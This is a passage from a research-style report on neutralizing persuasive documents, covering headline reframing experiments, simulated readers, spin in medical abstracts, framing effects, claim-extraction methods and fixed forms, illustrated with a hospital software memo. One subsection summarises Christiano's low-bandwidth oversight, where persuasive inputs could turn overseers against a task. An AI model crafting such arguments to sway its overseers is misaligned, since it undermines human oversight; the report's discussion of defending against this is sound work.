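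Feroz and Kunst also used language models to simulate the participants. Each simulated reader received a real participant's age, gender, race and questionnaire scores, then rated the same headlines. The table shows the change in ratings from the original to the rewritten headline among conservatives, with o3-mini simulating the readers. The bias scale runs from 0 to 6 and the others from 1 to 7.

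| Rating | Milder words: people | Milder words: simulated | Reframed: people | Reframed: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Open to its perspective | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Milder words made no significant difference to any of real readers' ratings. A small sample alone does not explain this, because the 95% confidence interval for trust ran from −0.07 to 0.17, so any benefit was probably less than a fifth of a point. When a separate group of 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side, they rated the milder one as less biased, but the difference was small (59.4 versus 63.1 out of 100). A decision-maker who receives only the normalized version cannot make this comparison.

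Reframing improved all four ratings among conservatives. Liberals showed no sign of resenting the change, and their trust rose slightly, by 0.16 points. The effect was larger among people who generally distrusted the media. Familiarity with the topic mattered more than the rewriting. In the second experiment, each one-standard-deviation increase in familiarity was associated with a 0.89-point increase in trust.

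The reframed headlines were not strictly neutral, because the instructions aimed them at a conservative audience, so they don't show that neutral wording works if the rewrite is deep enough. In the example above, the description under the original headline accused the White House of making it easier for businesses to discriminate. The reframed description said the White House intended to "simplify hiring regulations", which could permit discrimination. This more flattering account of the policy's purpose appears nowhere in the original headline or description.

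When conservative raters compared the two versions, they reported changed factual claims in 38.1% of judgments for reframing and 24.0% for milder words. The improvements persisted when Feroz and Kunst adjusted for how closely raters thought the two versions matched in meaning. Still, the experiment cannot show whether the improvements came from calmer sentences, a style that suited the audience, or altered content. Testing a deep rewrite that favoured neither side would address the question more directly, but neither experiment included one.

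The ratings also cover only ten headlines from one outlet, without the articles beneath them. Feroz and Kunst did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about the issues. They point out that the method would increase trust in a false headline as readily as in a true one. Normalization carries this danger too, because the director might trust a calm version of the hospital memo more even though it omits the same three adverse facts.

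### Simulated readers are a poor test

Feroz and Kunst give good reason not to rely on simulated readers when testing a rewriter, even though simulations are cheaper and faster than studies with people. They repeated their simulations with five more OpenAI models, and all six models predicted that milder words would improve every rating. The milder words had no detectable effect on real conservatives.

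The simulations did better on reframing, where they got the direction right among conservatives but exaggerated some effects. In people, distrust of the media predicted a larger effect, whereas the models tended to predict larger effects among those who identified strongly with their political side. Three of the six models also predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur. Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-5 produced the largest overestimates on three of the four ratings for reframing. All the simulated readers came from one company's models. Other companies' models might do better, but that would need to be tested against people.

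### Changing the tone of a full article

Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, tested a full article. Their team at the University of Delaware took a news story about the US disaster agency FEMA and had language models produce four versions. The tone was either neutral or highly emotional, and the article presented either several viewpoints or only one. (Khatiwada and colleagues call the number of viewpoints "framing", but it is closer to selection as this report uses the word.)

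Forty-five people read each version, and another 45 read the original. Nobody knew at first that a model had altered the text. The bias and trust scores below are out of 7, and the disgust and anxiety scores are out of 5.

| Version | Bias | Trust | Disgust | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 2.62 | 2.84 |
| Neutral, several viewpoints | 4.80 | 5.27 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Neutral, one viewpoint | 5.02 | 5.20 | 2.80 | 3.20 |
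| Emotional, several viewpoints | 5.36 | 5.44 | 3.36 | 3.40 |
| Emotional, one viewpoint | 5.16 | 5.42 | 3.36 | 3.53 |

Readers' ratings of bias and trust hardly differed between versions, and none of the differences were reliable. But both emotional versions provoked significantly more disgust than the original, and the emotional version with one viewpoint also provoked more anxiety. So wording can affect how readers feel without changing their opinion of the source, which is another reason not to use trust ratings as the only test of a rewriter.

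The neutral versions did not leave readers calmer than the original did. Disgust and anxiety were slightly higher with the neutral versions, but not significantly. The original was a conventional news story, so it may have had little emotional language to remove.

The neutral version with one viewpoint is the most relevant to the hospital memo, because its prose is sober but it leaves out counterarguments. Readers rated the imbalance in its arguments at 5.42 out of 7, compared with 5.33 for the original, so they apparently did not notice that the opposing views had been removed.

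These results are tentative because the experiment used one article and small groups, and some participants may not have paid much attention. Khatiwada and colleagues discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written answers, for reasons including copied text, irrelevant material and clearly AI-generated answers, but kept those participants' numerical ratings. Careless ratings would tend to hide real differences, so the lack of an effect on trust is weaker evidence than it would be if all participants had been attentive.

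After their first ratings, participants learned that a language model had modified the article, and saw the original. Their trust fell by about a quarter of a point, which could be due to the disclosure, seeing what had changed, or both. Still, many people would accept a rewriter in principle. Khatiwada and colleagues asked about a hypothetical AI summary that softened distressing language but left the facts alone. Of the 225 participants, 29.3% would be comfortable with it unconditionally, 33.8% only if it carried a clear label and 24.9% only with human oversight, while 8.9% would not be comfortable at all. The director should probably have both a label on the paraphrase and access to the original memo, though she may then read the persuasive version anyway.

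### Clinicians and spin

The SPIIN trial of spin in medical research, by Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), came closer to measuring belief. They define spin as reporting that convinces readers a treatment is more beneficial than the results show. They selected published abstracts of cancer trials in which the main result was not statistically significant but the conclusion contained spin, and wrote a second version of each abstract without the spin.

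Three hundred clinicians each read one abstract. Half got a version with spin and half a version without. They did not know the hypothesis. The main question was how beneficial they thought the treatment was, from 0 to 10.

Clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial than those who read one without spin (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the true effect could be very small or fairly substantial. They were also 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article. The two groups did not differ significantly in how important they considered the study or whether they thought another trial was needed.

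Yet the same clinicians rated the trial as less rigorous when the abstract contained spin, by 0.59 points. They seem to have thought somewhat less of the research but more of the treatment. Whether a rewrite improves readers' opinion of a document therefore doesn't reliably show whether it has protected their beliefs about the subject.

SPIIN is the best evidence here that rewriting a document can correct an expert's reading of it. But removing spin can take more than a neutral paraphrase. If an abstract's conclusion stresses an encouraging secondary result, a rewriter who must preserve every claim can only tone it down. Removing the spin means changing the conclusion to fit the main result, so the rewriter needs to know which result that was. In the hospital memo, a neutral paraphrase could change "a clear success" to "a success", but removing the spin would require asking what the trial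 set out to achieve.

SPIIN also did not measure treatment decisions. The clinicians gave their opinion of a treatment but did not choose one for a patient, so it is unclear whether a difference of 0.71 points would change what a doctor prescribes.

### Facts with no neutral wording

Everything so far assumes that a neutral wording exists and that the rewriter only has to find it. For some facts, there may be none. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, discuss an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group saw how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and another saw how many would have died:

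| | Surgery: alive | Radiation: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 | 32 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 | 66 | 78 |

The survival and death figures give the same information, since each is 100 minus the other. Yet 18% of people chose radiation over surgery when they saw the survival figures, and 44% did when they saw the deaths. Surgery carries an immediate risk of death, and people seem more impressed by a fall from ten deaths to none than by a rise from 90 survivors to 100. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients.

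"Ninety of 100 patients survive" and "ten of 100 patients die" are both the kind of plain statement a good paraphrase should contain, accurate and free of loaded adjectives and exaggeration. Researchers call this use of equivalent wordings for the same fact equivalency framing. Unlike the work on the MSNBC headlines, the experiment also recorded a choice, although a hypothetical one.

Several facts in the hospital memo can be described in more than one way. The fall in unfilled shifts from 6% to 4% is also a fall of two percentage points, a one-third reduction, or a rise in filled shifts from 94% to 96%. The one-third reduction sounds much more impressive than the rise from 94% to 96%. The vendor's offer is 30% off the first year, $72,000 off, or a first-year price of $168,000. A drafter who wants the sale can choose the most flattering description of each fact, and a rewriter who looks only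 for biased words will leave all of those choices in place.

### Printing both versions

An obvious remedy is to print both descriptions. The survey result would become "14 of the 20 nurses prefer the new software and six do not", which adds only four words and stops the drafter from choosing which group to mention. The director can also see that both describe the same result, so she has less reason to react to only one.

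There is some indirect support for describing a number both ways. Reviewing earlier work on political communication, Khatiwada and colleagues report that competing or balanced frames tend to weaken the effect of any single frame. But the result may not carry over, because rival political frames usually raise different considerations, such as free speech and public safety, while two descriptions of one number do not.

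Printing both descriptions also does not settle which should carry more weight. If people choose differently after reading about survival than after reading about deaths, someone who reads both still has to form one judgement, which may not fall halfway between. One version also has to come first. There are often more than two possible descriptions, as with the unfilled shifts, and printing four versions of every figure would make a short memo tiresome. It would also give extra space to facts that contain a percentage. The payroll connection has no natural opposite, so it would get one line while the shifts got several.

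A more workable rule is to fix the convention before anyone sees the draft. The rewriter could always give counts out of the total, both sides of a survey, and the levels before and after a change instead of a percentage reduction. A convention isn't neutral either, since a hospital that always reported deaths might steer some patients towards radiation. But it would treat every option the same way and stop the drafter from picking the convenient description for each fact. The rewriter could then give both descriptions only for the one or two figures most likely to affect the decision, where an extra line adds little reading and a difference like the one between 18% and 44% would matter a great deal.

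## How is a document turned into a list of claims?

Turning a document into a claim list changes it more than paraphrasing does, because the rewriter splits up the drafter's sentences and discards their order. Most methods come from automated fact-checking, in which software breaks a long text into small statements and checks each one against evidence. These methods favour plain, specific statements, which suits normalization. However, the hospital director has to consider warnings that nobody can verify yet, which a fact-checker can ignore.

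Current methods build on two earlier ideas. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) described how to rewrite a sentence so that it makes sense outside its original text and keeps its meaning. *Get the gist?* (2023) points out that this is stricter than summarizing, because a sentence in a summary may still depend on its surroundings. *FActScore* (2023) then scored texts by their atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is the share of these facts that a reference source supports. It does not penalize omissions, so a text with very few facts can score well.

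### Taking the memo apart

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a method called Claimify in unusual detail. Ordinary software splits the text into sentences, and a language model then processes each sentence in three stages. To see how this works, suppose the hospital memo had a second paragraph, which draws conclusions but adds no new facts:

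> Unfilled shifts fell because ward managers had more time to find cover. This may also reduce spending on agency nurses. The software will stop us losing nurses over unfair rosters.

The results below come from applying Claimify's rules by hand, and a model might make different choices.

The selection stage keeps only what someone could check. The model reads each sentence along with the five before it and the five after it. It does this three times, and the sentence survives if at least two of the three attempts find something checkable. Here is one sentence from the first paragraph:

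| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Draft | "Ward managers, long burdened by paperwork, have won back five precious hours every week, with roster time down from nine hours to just four." |
| After selection | "Ward managers' roster time is down from nine hours a week to four." |

The model drops "precious" because it expresses an opinion, and does not have to recognize the word as persuasive. It also drops two whole sentences, "The trial has been a clear success" and "We recommend going ahead."

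The disambiguation stage deals with words and sentences that have more than one meaning. In "It works seamlessly with our payroll system", for example, the model replaces "it" with "the software". Grammar can also create ambiguity: "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at each company or only one at each. Claimify resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning after seeing the context. Otherwise, it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.

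That rule is cautious for fact-checking but risky for normalization, because a drafter could get an adverse fact dropped by wording it ambiguously. The rewriter should probably print an ambiguous sentence unchanged and mark it as unclear.

The decomposition stage splits what is left into separate claims and adds the context each one needs. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "John Smith supports government regulations", a claim taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. Without that context, a fact-checker who finds that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare might wrongly mark the claim false.

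Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets, so the director could see which words came from the rewriter. But the rewriter can only add context that the draft contains. The memo omits the fact that the trial covered just two wards, so even a careful claim list could leave the director thinking that managers across the hospital had saved five hours a week.

### Keeping causes and hedges

The first sentence of the second paragraph contains three claims: unfilled shifts fell, managers had more time to find cover, and the extra time caused the fall. A rewriter who splits the sentence at "because" keeps the first two claims but loses the third.

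Losing the cause might do little harm here, since the memo offers no evidence for it. But if another memo explained that the software went down because the hospital's own network failed, leaving out the cause would make the outages look like the vendor's fault.

Some quality measures do not detect the loss of causal links between claims. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) presents software that checks and repairs claim lists. The paper's example splits "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into one claim about the crash and one about the website. This split gets full marks for making one assertion per claim and for preserving names, dates and numbers. Tran and colleagues note that the second claim no longer has a time, but do not mention the missing cause. In one of their test sets, 72% of the sentences contained "because", and the reference answers were also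 split at conjunctions, so a high score on that set is not evidence that causal links were preserved.

One remedy is to identify the links in a sentence before splitting it. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) have their model list any causes, comparisons, time relations, negations and attributions in a sentence, then write claims that preserve them.

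Another is to store the links as labelled parts of a claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches qualifiers for details such as time, place and cause. In the memo, the core claim would be that unfilled shifts fell from 6% to 4%. "During the trial" and the drafter's explanation would be separate qualifiers, so the director could accept the figures and still doubt the explanation.

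A claim list can store hedges in the same way. The memo's second paragraph says that the software "may" reduce spending on agency nurses, and a claim list that dropped "may" would be more persuasive than the draft. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), a language model extracts the exact words that express doubt about each medical finding. A rewriter could likewise keep a hedge such as "may" or "around" beside its claim, making it easy to check that the final wording still includes it.

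### Merging claims and attaching evidence

The memo mentions the fall in unfilled shifts twice, and gives the time managers saved both as "five precious hours" and as a drop from nine hours to four. The rewriter needs to merge these repeats. Tran and colleagues do this by converting each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then deleting one of any two claims with a similarity of at least 0.92. A claim about Einstein's theory of relativity and one about his Nobel Prize had a similarity of 0.41. Such a high threshold should rarely delete a distinct fact, but it may miss repeats that are worded very differently.

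Next, the rewriter attaches the evidence. Fact-checking software usually searches the web or an encyclopedia, but the evidence for this memo would be in trial records, survey results and the vendor's quote. If the rewriter has only the memo, it can at least show which claims come with some basis and which come with none:

| | Claim | Basis given in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [During the trial,] ward managers' time on rosters fell from nine hours a week to four | Trial |
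| 2 | [During the trial,] unfilled shifts fell from 6% to 4% | Trial |
| 3 | Of the 20 nurses surveyed, 14 prefer the new software | Survey |
| 4 | The software works with the hospital's payroll system | None |
| 5 | The vendor is offering 30% off the first year [of the licence] | Vendor's offer |
| 6 | The licence costs $240,000 a year at full price | None |
| 7 | Each nurse will need around six hours of training [to use the software] | None |
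| 8 | The drafter believes that unfilled shifts fell because managers had more time to find cover | None |
| 9 | The drafter believes that the software may reduce spending on agency nurses | None |
| 10 | The drafter expects the software to stop nurses leaving over unfair rosters [assumes that nurses leave for this reason] | None |

Claimify would probably have dropped claims 9 and 10, for reasons discussed below.

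### How well extraction works

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They used GPT-4o to extract the claims for every method and to do most of the judging.

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details kept | Uncheckable details left out | Claims with adequate context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
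| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Claimify rarely adds anything that isn't in the source, and it has the best balance between keeping facts and removing opinions. But it loses about one in eight checkable details. Its lowest score in the table is for context. For 11.5% of its claims, restoring the missing context changed whether a search found supporting evidence.

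These figures may somewhat overstate performance. The analysis of details used only the 81% of sentences on which the human and automatic labels agreed, which probably excluded some of the hardest ones. The Copilot answers were also not written to persuade, so a slanted memo could be harder.

Adding context to a claim can make it less faithful to the source. On a set of long, often technical answers, two judge models rated 98.5% and 98.1% of TriQua's claims as following from the text, compared with 97.0% and 95.7% of VeriScore's. VeriScore's claims were more often understandable on their own, but Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes achieved this by adding information that was not in the source.

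The choice of model also matters. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, reports extraction scores (F1) of 0.707 for a small open model, 0.895 for o4-mini and 0.915 for GPT-5-mini. Most of the gap came from claims that the small model missed. *Peerify* used the small model anyway because there was a lot of text to process, but a hospital with one memo could easily use a stronger one.

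### Judgements, forecasts and assumptions

Claimify's rules exclude opinions, recommendations, speculation and statements about missing information. *Peerify* also filters out speculative statements. Such rules could remove some of the most important sentences from a decision memo. Claimify's rules would exclude "The vendor may raise its price after the first year" as speculation and "We have no information on how the software affects patients" as a statement about missing information.

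A rule against speculation could even make the list more favourable to a purchase than the draft was. Supporters can often point to results from a trial, while many of the risks have not happened yet and can only be stated with "may" or "could". The rule would then remove more warnings than benefits.

Attributing a forecast to its source avoids the problem. Claimify is instructed to keep the sentence "Some economists anticipate the new regulation will immediately double production costs", because someone could check whether economists do anticipate this. The rewriter can treat the drafter's forecasts in the same way, as in claims 9 and 10. It should also note when a forecast has no amount or date, because a promise to spend less on agency nurses is almost impossible to prove wrong without them.

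The list can include value judgements if it attributes them to the drafter. "The drafter recommends buying the software" is a fact about the drafter, and the rewriter could put it in a separate group after the other claims. The director would then know what the drafter concluded without mistaking it for a trial result, although the recommendation could still sway her.

Presuppositions are harder to spot. "The software will stop us losing nurses over unfair rosters" assumes that the rosters are unfair and that nurses leave because of them. The director might reject the forecast and still accept these assumptions without noticing. If the rewriter lists them as ordinary claims, they look like something the drafter had established. A bracketed note, as in claim 10, makes them explicit without suggesting that the drafter had established them.

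### Choosing the order

The list also needs an order. Order can affect persuasion, but studies differ on which position has the most influence. In 1925, Lund found that people were influenced more by whichever document they read first, regardless of the side it took. Cromwell found the opposite in 1950. The encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* reports that later studies found an advantage for the first message, for the last or for neither. One hypothesis from 1959 is that persuasion works like memory, so when two messages follow each other without a delay, the first interferes with the second and has more effect. The director would read her list in one sitting, which might favour the early claims. But much of this research concerns whole messages, and the effect of order could be much smaller for single lines in a list.

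*Inferring the importance of arguments* offers another explanation, that readers expect important arguments in certain places and give extra weight to whatever they find there. If so, it might help to tell the director that the order carries no meaning. A warning could also help. An article from Temple Law School describes a 1968 review in which Lawson was fairly confident that jurors are swayed by what they hear first, and found a study suggesting that a warning might offset the effect.

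The rewriter does not need to settle which position in the list is strongest, because the aim is to stop the drafter from choosing the order. The table compares three ways of ordering the seven factual claims from the memo's first paragraph. The score is the ordering measure from JANUS, where 0.5 is balanced and 1 means that every favourable claim comes before every adverse one.

| Order | Score | What the drafter can still influence |
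|---|---|---|
| Original memo | 1.0 | The whole order |
| Random | 0.5 on average | How many claims each side has |
| By topic | 0.5 with cost first, 0.8 with cost last | How many claims each topic has, and the topics themselves if they come from the draft |
| Alternating, favourable first | 0.3 | Which adverse claims are available to set against the favourable ones |

Random order is the hardest for a drafter to exploit, but it is fair only on average. With five favourable claims and two adverse ones, the list has a two in seven chance of opening with at least three favourable claims. If many people read the document, each can get a different shuffle, but the director sees only one. Shuffling also separates claims that belong together, such as the licence fee and the discount.

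Grouping by topic keeps those claims together and makes the list easier to use. The scores for this grouping assume three topics: cost, trial results and software setup. Moving cost from first to last raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8, so the hospital should set the order of topics before it sees a draft. Otherwise, the order could end up following the drafter's own headings.

Alternating favourable and adverse claims may be the most misleading order, even though it looks the most balanced. The memo has only two adverse claims, so the list would end with three favourable ones in a row. A drafter could also pair its strongest benefits with weak objections, such as six hours of training. The rewriter would also have to label every claim as favourable or adverse, which is awkward for a survey in which 14 nurses prefer the software and six do not.

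For a single reader, topics fixed in advance with a random order inside each one are probably the best compromise.

Whatever order the claims are in, readers may connect neighbouring ones. If a fuller list had "The software went down twice during the trial" just before "Two of the five nearby hospitals that bought the software have stopped using it", the director might conclude that those hospitals stopped because of outages, which neither claim states.

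Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test based on this problem in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They split summaries of books and television episodes into events, rearranged the events and had a language model write them up as though they had happened in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who later goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to provoke the violence.

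Checking the facts one at a time did not expose the false stories. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the FActScore method scored 50.5 and the best evaluator scored 64.2. Zheng and colleagues tested software, so their results do not show how often people would be fooled. The results are still a good reason to keep dates and stated causes inside each claim, so that reordering the claims cannot remove them.

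### One fact, four claims

A rewriter can also create new emphasis by accident. Suppose it splits the managers' time saving into four claims:

1. The hospital held a trial of the scheduling software.
2. Before the trial, ward managers spent nine hours a week on rosters.
3. During the trial, ward managers spent four hours a week on rosters.
4. Ward managers' time on rosters fell by five hours a week.

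The list now has eight favourable claims and two adverse ones. If all the claims are the same length, the emphasis score is:

> (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6

The unsplit list scored 0.43 and the original memo 0.45, so the claim list is more lopsided than the draft it was supposed to correct. This would matter even more if readers respond to the number of claims.

Extractors differ widely in how finely they split a text. Across six sets of texts, Magomere and colleagues report an average of 22.92 claims per text with FActScore's instructions, 8.14 with their own method and 1.66 with DyDecomp, which often leaves a text whole. Three of the researchers rated the claims without knowing which method had produced them, and they almost always found overlapping claims in FActScore's lists. Some claims in those lists were trivial, such as the claim that a particular date is a date.

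A sentence can be split into ever smaller claims, with no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California could eventually yield the claim "California exists", and they do not judge quality by how finely a text is split. Yet one example in Claimify's own instructions turns a single sentence, about two people discussing how mentorship and networking can lead to promotions and raises, into 12 claims that cover every combination of person, activity and benefit. A drafter who knew this could get three favourable claims from one sentence by writing that the software works with the payroll, holiday and sick-leave systems.

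Merging claims works better than deleting duplicates, which would not help much because the four claims about rosters contain different information. The extraction instructions in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) require one claim when the same statement applies to several things, so a single claim would cover the three systems. For a decision memo, the rewriter could go further and allow only one claim for each result, cost or condition, which would also combine the four claims about rosters.

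Merging too many claims into one makes the result harder to check. Merging can also soften bad news. For example, "The licence costs $240,000 a year, with 30% off the first year" puts a reassurance right after the cost, as a slanted draft might.

Alternatively, weighting each of the four claims as a quarter of a claim returns the emphasis score to 0.43. But the director would still read four lines about rosters, so the rewriter should print them as details under a single numbered claim.

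Giving whole facts equal weight is not neutral either. *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains that FActScore assumes every atomic fact is equally important. This assumption is convenient for measuring accuracy but suits a decision memo less well. Someone has to choose which facts deserve more weight, and if the drafter chooses, the drafter again controls the emphasis. The hospital could set the weights itself, preferably before anyone there has read the draft.

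## What does a fixed form add when the reader sets its fields?

A fixed form can start from what the reader wants to know, while a paraphrase or claim list starts from what the drafter chose to write. If the operations director writes her questions before the draft exists, she can see which ones it leaves unanswered because their fields are blank, although the form can't supply the missing facts.

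If she wrote the questions after reading the memo, she would probably ask about roster time, staff opinion and payroll, because the memo covers them. Every field would then have an answer, and the form would repeat the drafter's selection of topics.

### A form for the hospital memo

Suppose the director considers what could make her refuse the software and writes six questions. Each has three possible answers, plus "not answered". The rewriter completes the form using only the memo. The last column shows how someone with all ten facts would complete it.

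| Question | Possible answers | From the memo | From all ten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward managers' weekly roster time during the trial | Fell by two hours or more / changed by less / rose by two hours or more | Fell by two hours or more | Fell by two hours or more |
| Surveyed nurses' opinion | Most prefer the software / no clear majority / most prefer the old method | Most prefer the software | Most prefer the software |
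| Yearly licence cost at full price | Under $100,000 / $100,000 to $200,000 / over $200,000 | Over $200,000 | Over $200,000 |
| Outages during the trial | None / one / two or more | Not answered | Two or more |
| Earliest exit from the contract | Within a year / in one to three years / after more than three years | Not answered | After more than three years |
| Nearby hospitals that bought the software | All still use it / some have stopped / all have stopped | Not answered | Some have stopped |

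The three blanks match the three adverse facts the drafter left out. The director can send the form back, or call the vendor and the other hospitals herself. She cannot tell from a blank whether the answer is bad or whether the drafter knew it, although theories of voluntary disclosure give her some reason to be suspicious.

This example favors the form, because whoever wrote its questions already knew the ten facts. A real director would probably ask about the cost and the contract, and perhaps about outages, but she might never think to ask about the nearby hospitals. If the hospital reused the form for every software purchase, staff could improve it by adding a question each time a purchase went wrong for a reason nobody had asked about.

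The blanks are also reliable only if the rewriter does not guess. A careless rewriter might choose "none" under outages because the memo claims that the software "works seamlessly" with the payroll system. To prevent this, the hospital could require the rewriter to attach a supporting sentence from the memo to each answer and to choose "not answered" if there isn't one.

### Closed and open fields

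All six fields are closed, with answers the director has already worded, so the drafter cannot add "precious" or "just", or choose between a percentage and a count. But these answers leave out detail. "Most prefer the software" would be the right answer for both 14 nurses out of 20 and 1,400 out of 2,000, though the larger survey would be much stronger evidence. Similarly, "Over $200,000" covers both $240,000 and $2 million.

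An open field can hold those details, but it also lets the drafter write persuasively again. Suppose the trial lasted 90 days, or 2,160 hours. Under outages, the drafter could write "Available for more than 99% of the trial", which would be true, since 11 hours is about 0.5% of the total. The director would not learn that the software had failed twice, and there would be no blank field to alert her that something was missing.

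A field that accepts only numbers is a useful compromise. "Number of outages: 2" and "Total hours: 11" keep the detail but leave no room for adjectives, and the director has chosen the units. Some questions still need free text, such as why the software went down. The rewriter can paraphrase those answers or split them into claims, though both methods have limits.

### How much a form can carry

The difference between a form and a memo can be put in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A field with four options carries at most two bits, so six of them carry at most 12:

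> 4⁶ = 4,096 = 2¹²

The director can therefore receive only 4,096 different documents, so the form carries at most 12 bits. If the drafter of a 500-word memo picked every word freely from a vocabulary of 10,000, each word would carry log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, and the memo would carry about 6,600. Real sentences are far more predictable, but even at five bits a word, the memo would carry 2,500 bits, about 200 times as much as the form.

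At the same rate, adding an open comments box with a 20-word limit would let the form carry another 100 bits, eight times as much as all six closed fields together.

A drafter with thousands of bits can adjust the tone, order and examples until it finds a combination that persuades this particular reader. With 12 bits, it can only choose the answers on the form. If the director also wrote her decision rule in advance, such as refusing any software that had two or more outages and has no exit within three years, the drafter could influence her only through those answers.

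Even a small capacity may be enough to mislead the director, because recommending the wrong option takes only one bit. A drafter could recommend a terrible purchase using a form whose only field is "buy / do not buy". In the six-field form, changing the contract answer to "within a year" could settle the decision. Low capacity limits how a drafter can persuade, but it doesn't make the answers true. A false answer might do more harm in a closed form than in a memo, where an odd or evasive sentence could make the director suspicious. For the answers that matter most, she also needs the evidence, such as the relevant clause of the contract.

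### Low-bandwidth oversight

AI safety researchers have considered a more extreme version of this restriction. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Paul Christiano discusses amplification, a proposal in which many copies of an overseer answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and combining the answers. He worries about attacks, which are messages, perhaps clever arguments, that could turn an overseer against the task. Adding more copies does not help, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade the others.

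Christiano's solution is to keep splitting questions until each piece is too simple to contain an attack. This became known as low-bandwidth oversight, because each overseer may look only at inputs from a restricted set. For the plan to work, the simplest attack must be more complex than the simplest pieces that the overseers need to handle. He defines the complexity of a question Q as:

> k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

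Here µ(Q) is the probability that a person picking questions at random, using any method that isn't actively malicious, would come up with Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question with a probability of one in 4,096 has a complexity of 12 bits. Christiano expects a better definition to replace this one.

He feels "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ such questions contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰. These numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. The hospital's form is well below 27 bits, and the director could extend it to 13 four-option fields without exceeding that limit. The 20-word comments box would reach about 100 bits by itself.

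The comparison is loose because Christiano's figures are intuitions about a careful expert who has studied the dangers, and what he calls an attack is much more drastic than a nudge towards buying software. Fewer bits could be enough to influence a busy director.

People can also test a small set of inputs. Christiano estimates that ten people, each writing a question every 30 seconds during working hours, would produce about 2 million a year. He suspects that some deliberate searching would find attacks ten to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so he considers it feasible to test whether 100 million random questions contain one. At 30 seconds each, one person could read all 4,096 of the hospital's possible forms in about 34 hours and look for combinations of answers that might mislead, whereas nobody could check every possible memo.

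The main objection is that such an overseer may be too limited to compete with one that reads everything. In an example Christiano takes from Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, a person may translate a sentence well without being able to explain how, so the translation gets worse if nobody sees the whole sentence. If the task is split into small enough pieces, the system may not know any French and may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts that this "impoverished overseer" would lose some abilities. He hopes it could make up for them by learning from outside sources, including human experts, but acknowledges that using those sources has its own risks.

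The director could lose something similar, because part of her skill may be reading a full account of a trial and noticing that its parts don't fit together. She can't do that with six short answers. If the drafter is honest and capable, she might well decide better from its memo. The form makes more sense when she has little reason to trust the drafter, or when the hospital makes the same kind of decision often enough to know which questions matter.

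### Drug facts boxes

The best evidence on whether a standard form helps readers comes from medicine. In *The Drug Facts Box* (2013), Schwartz and Woloshin describe a one-page table they designed to show a prescription drug's benefits and harms. It puts results for people who took the drug beside results for people who did not. Most of the data come from reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which are public but often hundreds of pages long.

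One of their examples is Abilify, an antipsychotic that some people take with an antidepressant. An advertisement for it gave no figures on how well it worked. According to the box, patients on Abilify improved by three points more on a 60-point depression scale than patients on placebo, and an additional 21% of them developed akathisia, a severe restlessness.

A facts box also fixes how the numbers appear, so a drug company cannot choose the more impressive description. An advertisement for the cholesterol drug Lipitor claimed that it cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". The four-year risk was 2.8% without the drug and 1.5% with it, a difference of 1.3 percentage points.

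Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Gilbert Welch published two randomized trials of the box in 2009, one using advertisements for two heartburn drugs and the other using advertisements for two drugs that prevent heart disease. The heartburn trial had 231 participants and the other had 219, all aged 35 to 70 and answering by mail (The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site). Some received the advertisements with facts boxes, and the rest with the standard small print on risks and side effects. The first result below comes from Schwartz and Woloshin, and the other two from Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, an article in their medical school's magazine.

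| Outcome | With facts boxes | With standard text |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Knew that this drug was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Knew how much the heart drug reduced the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

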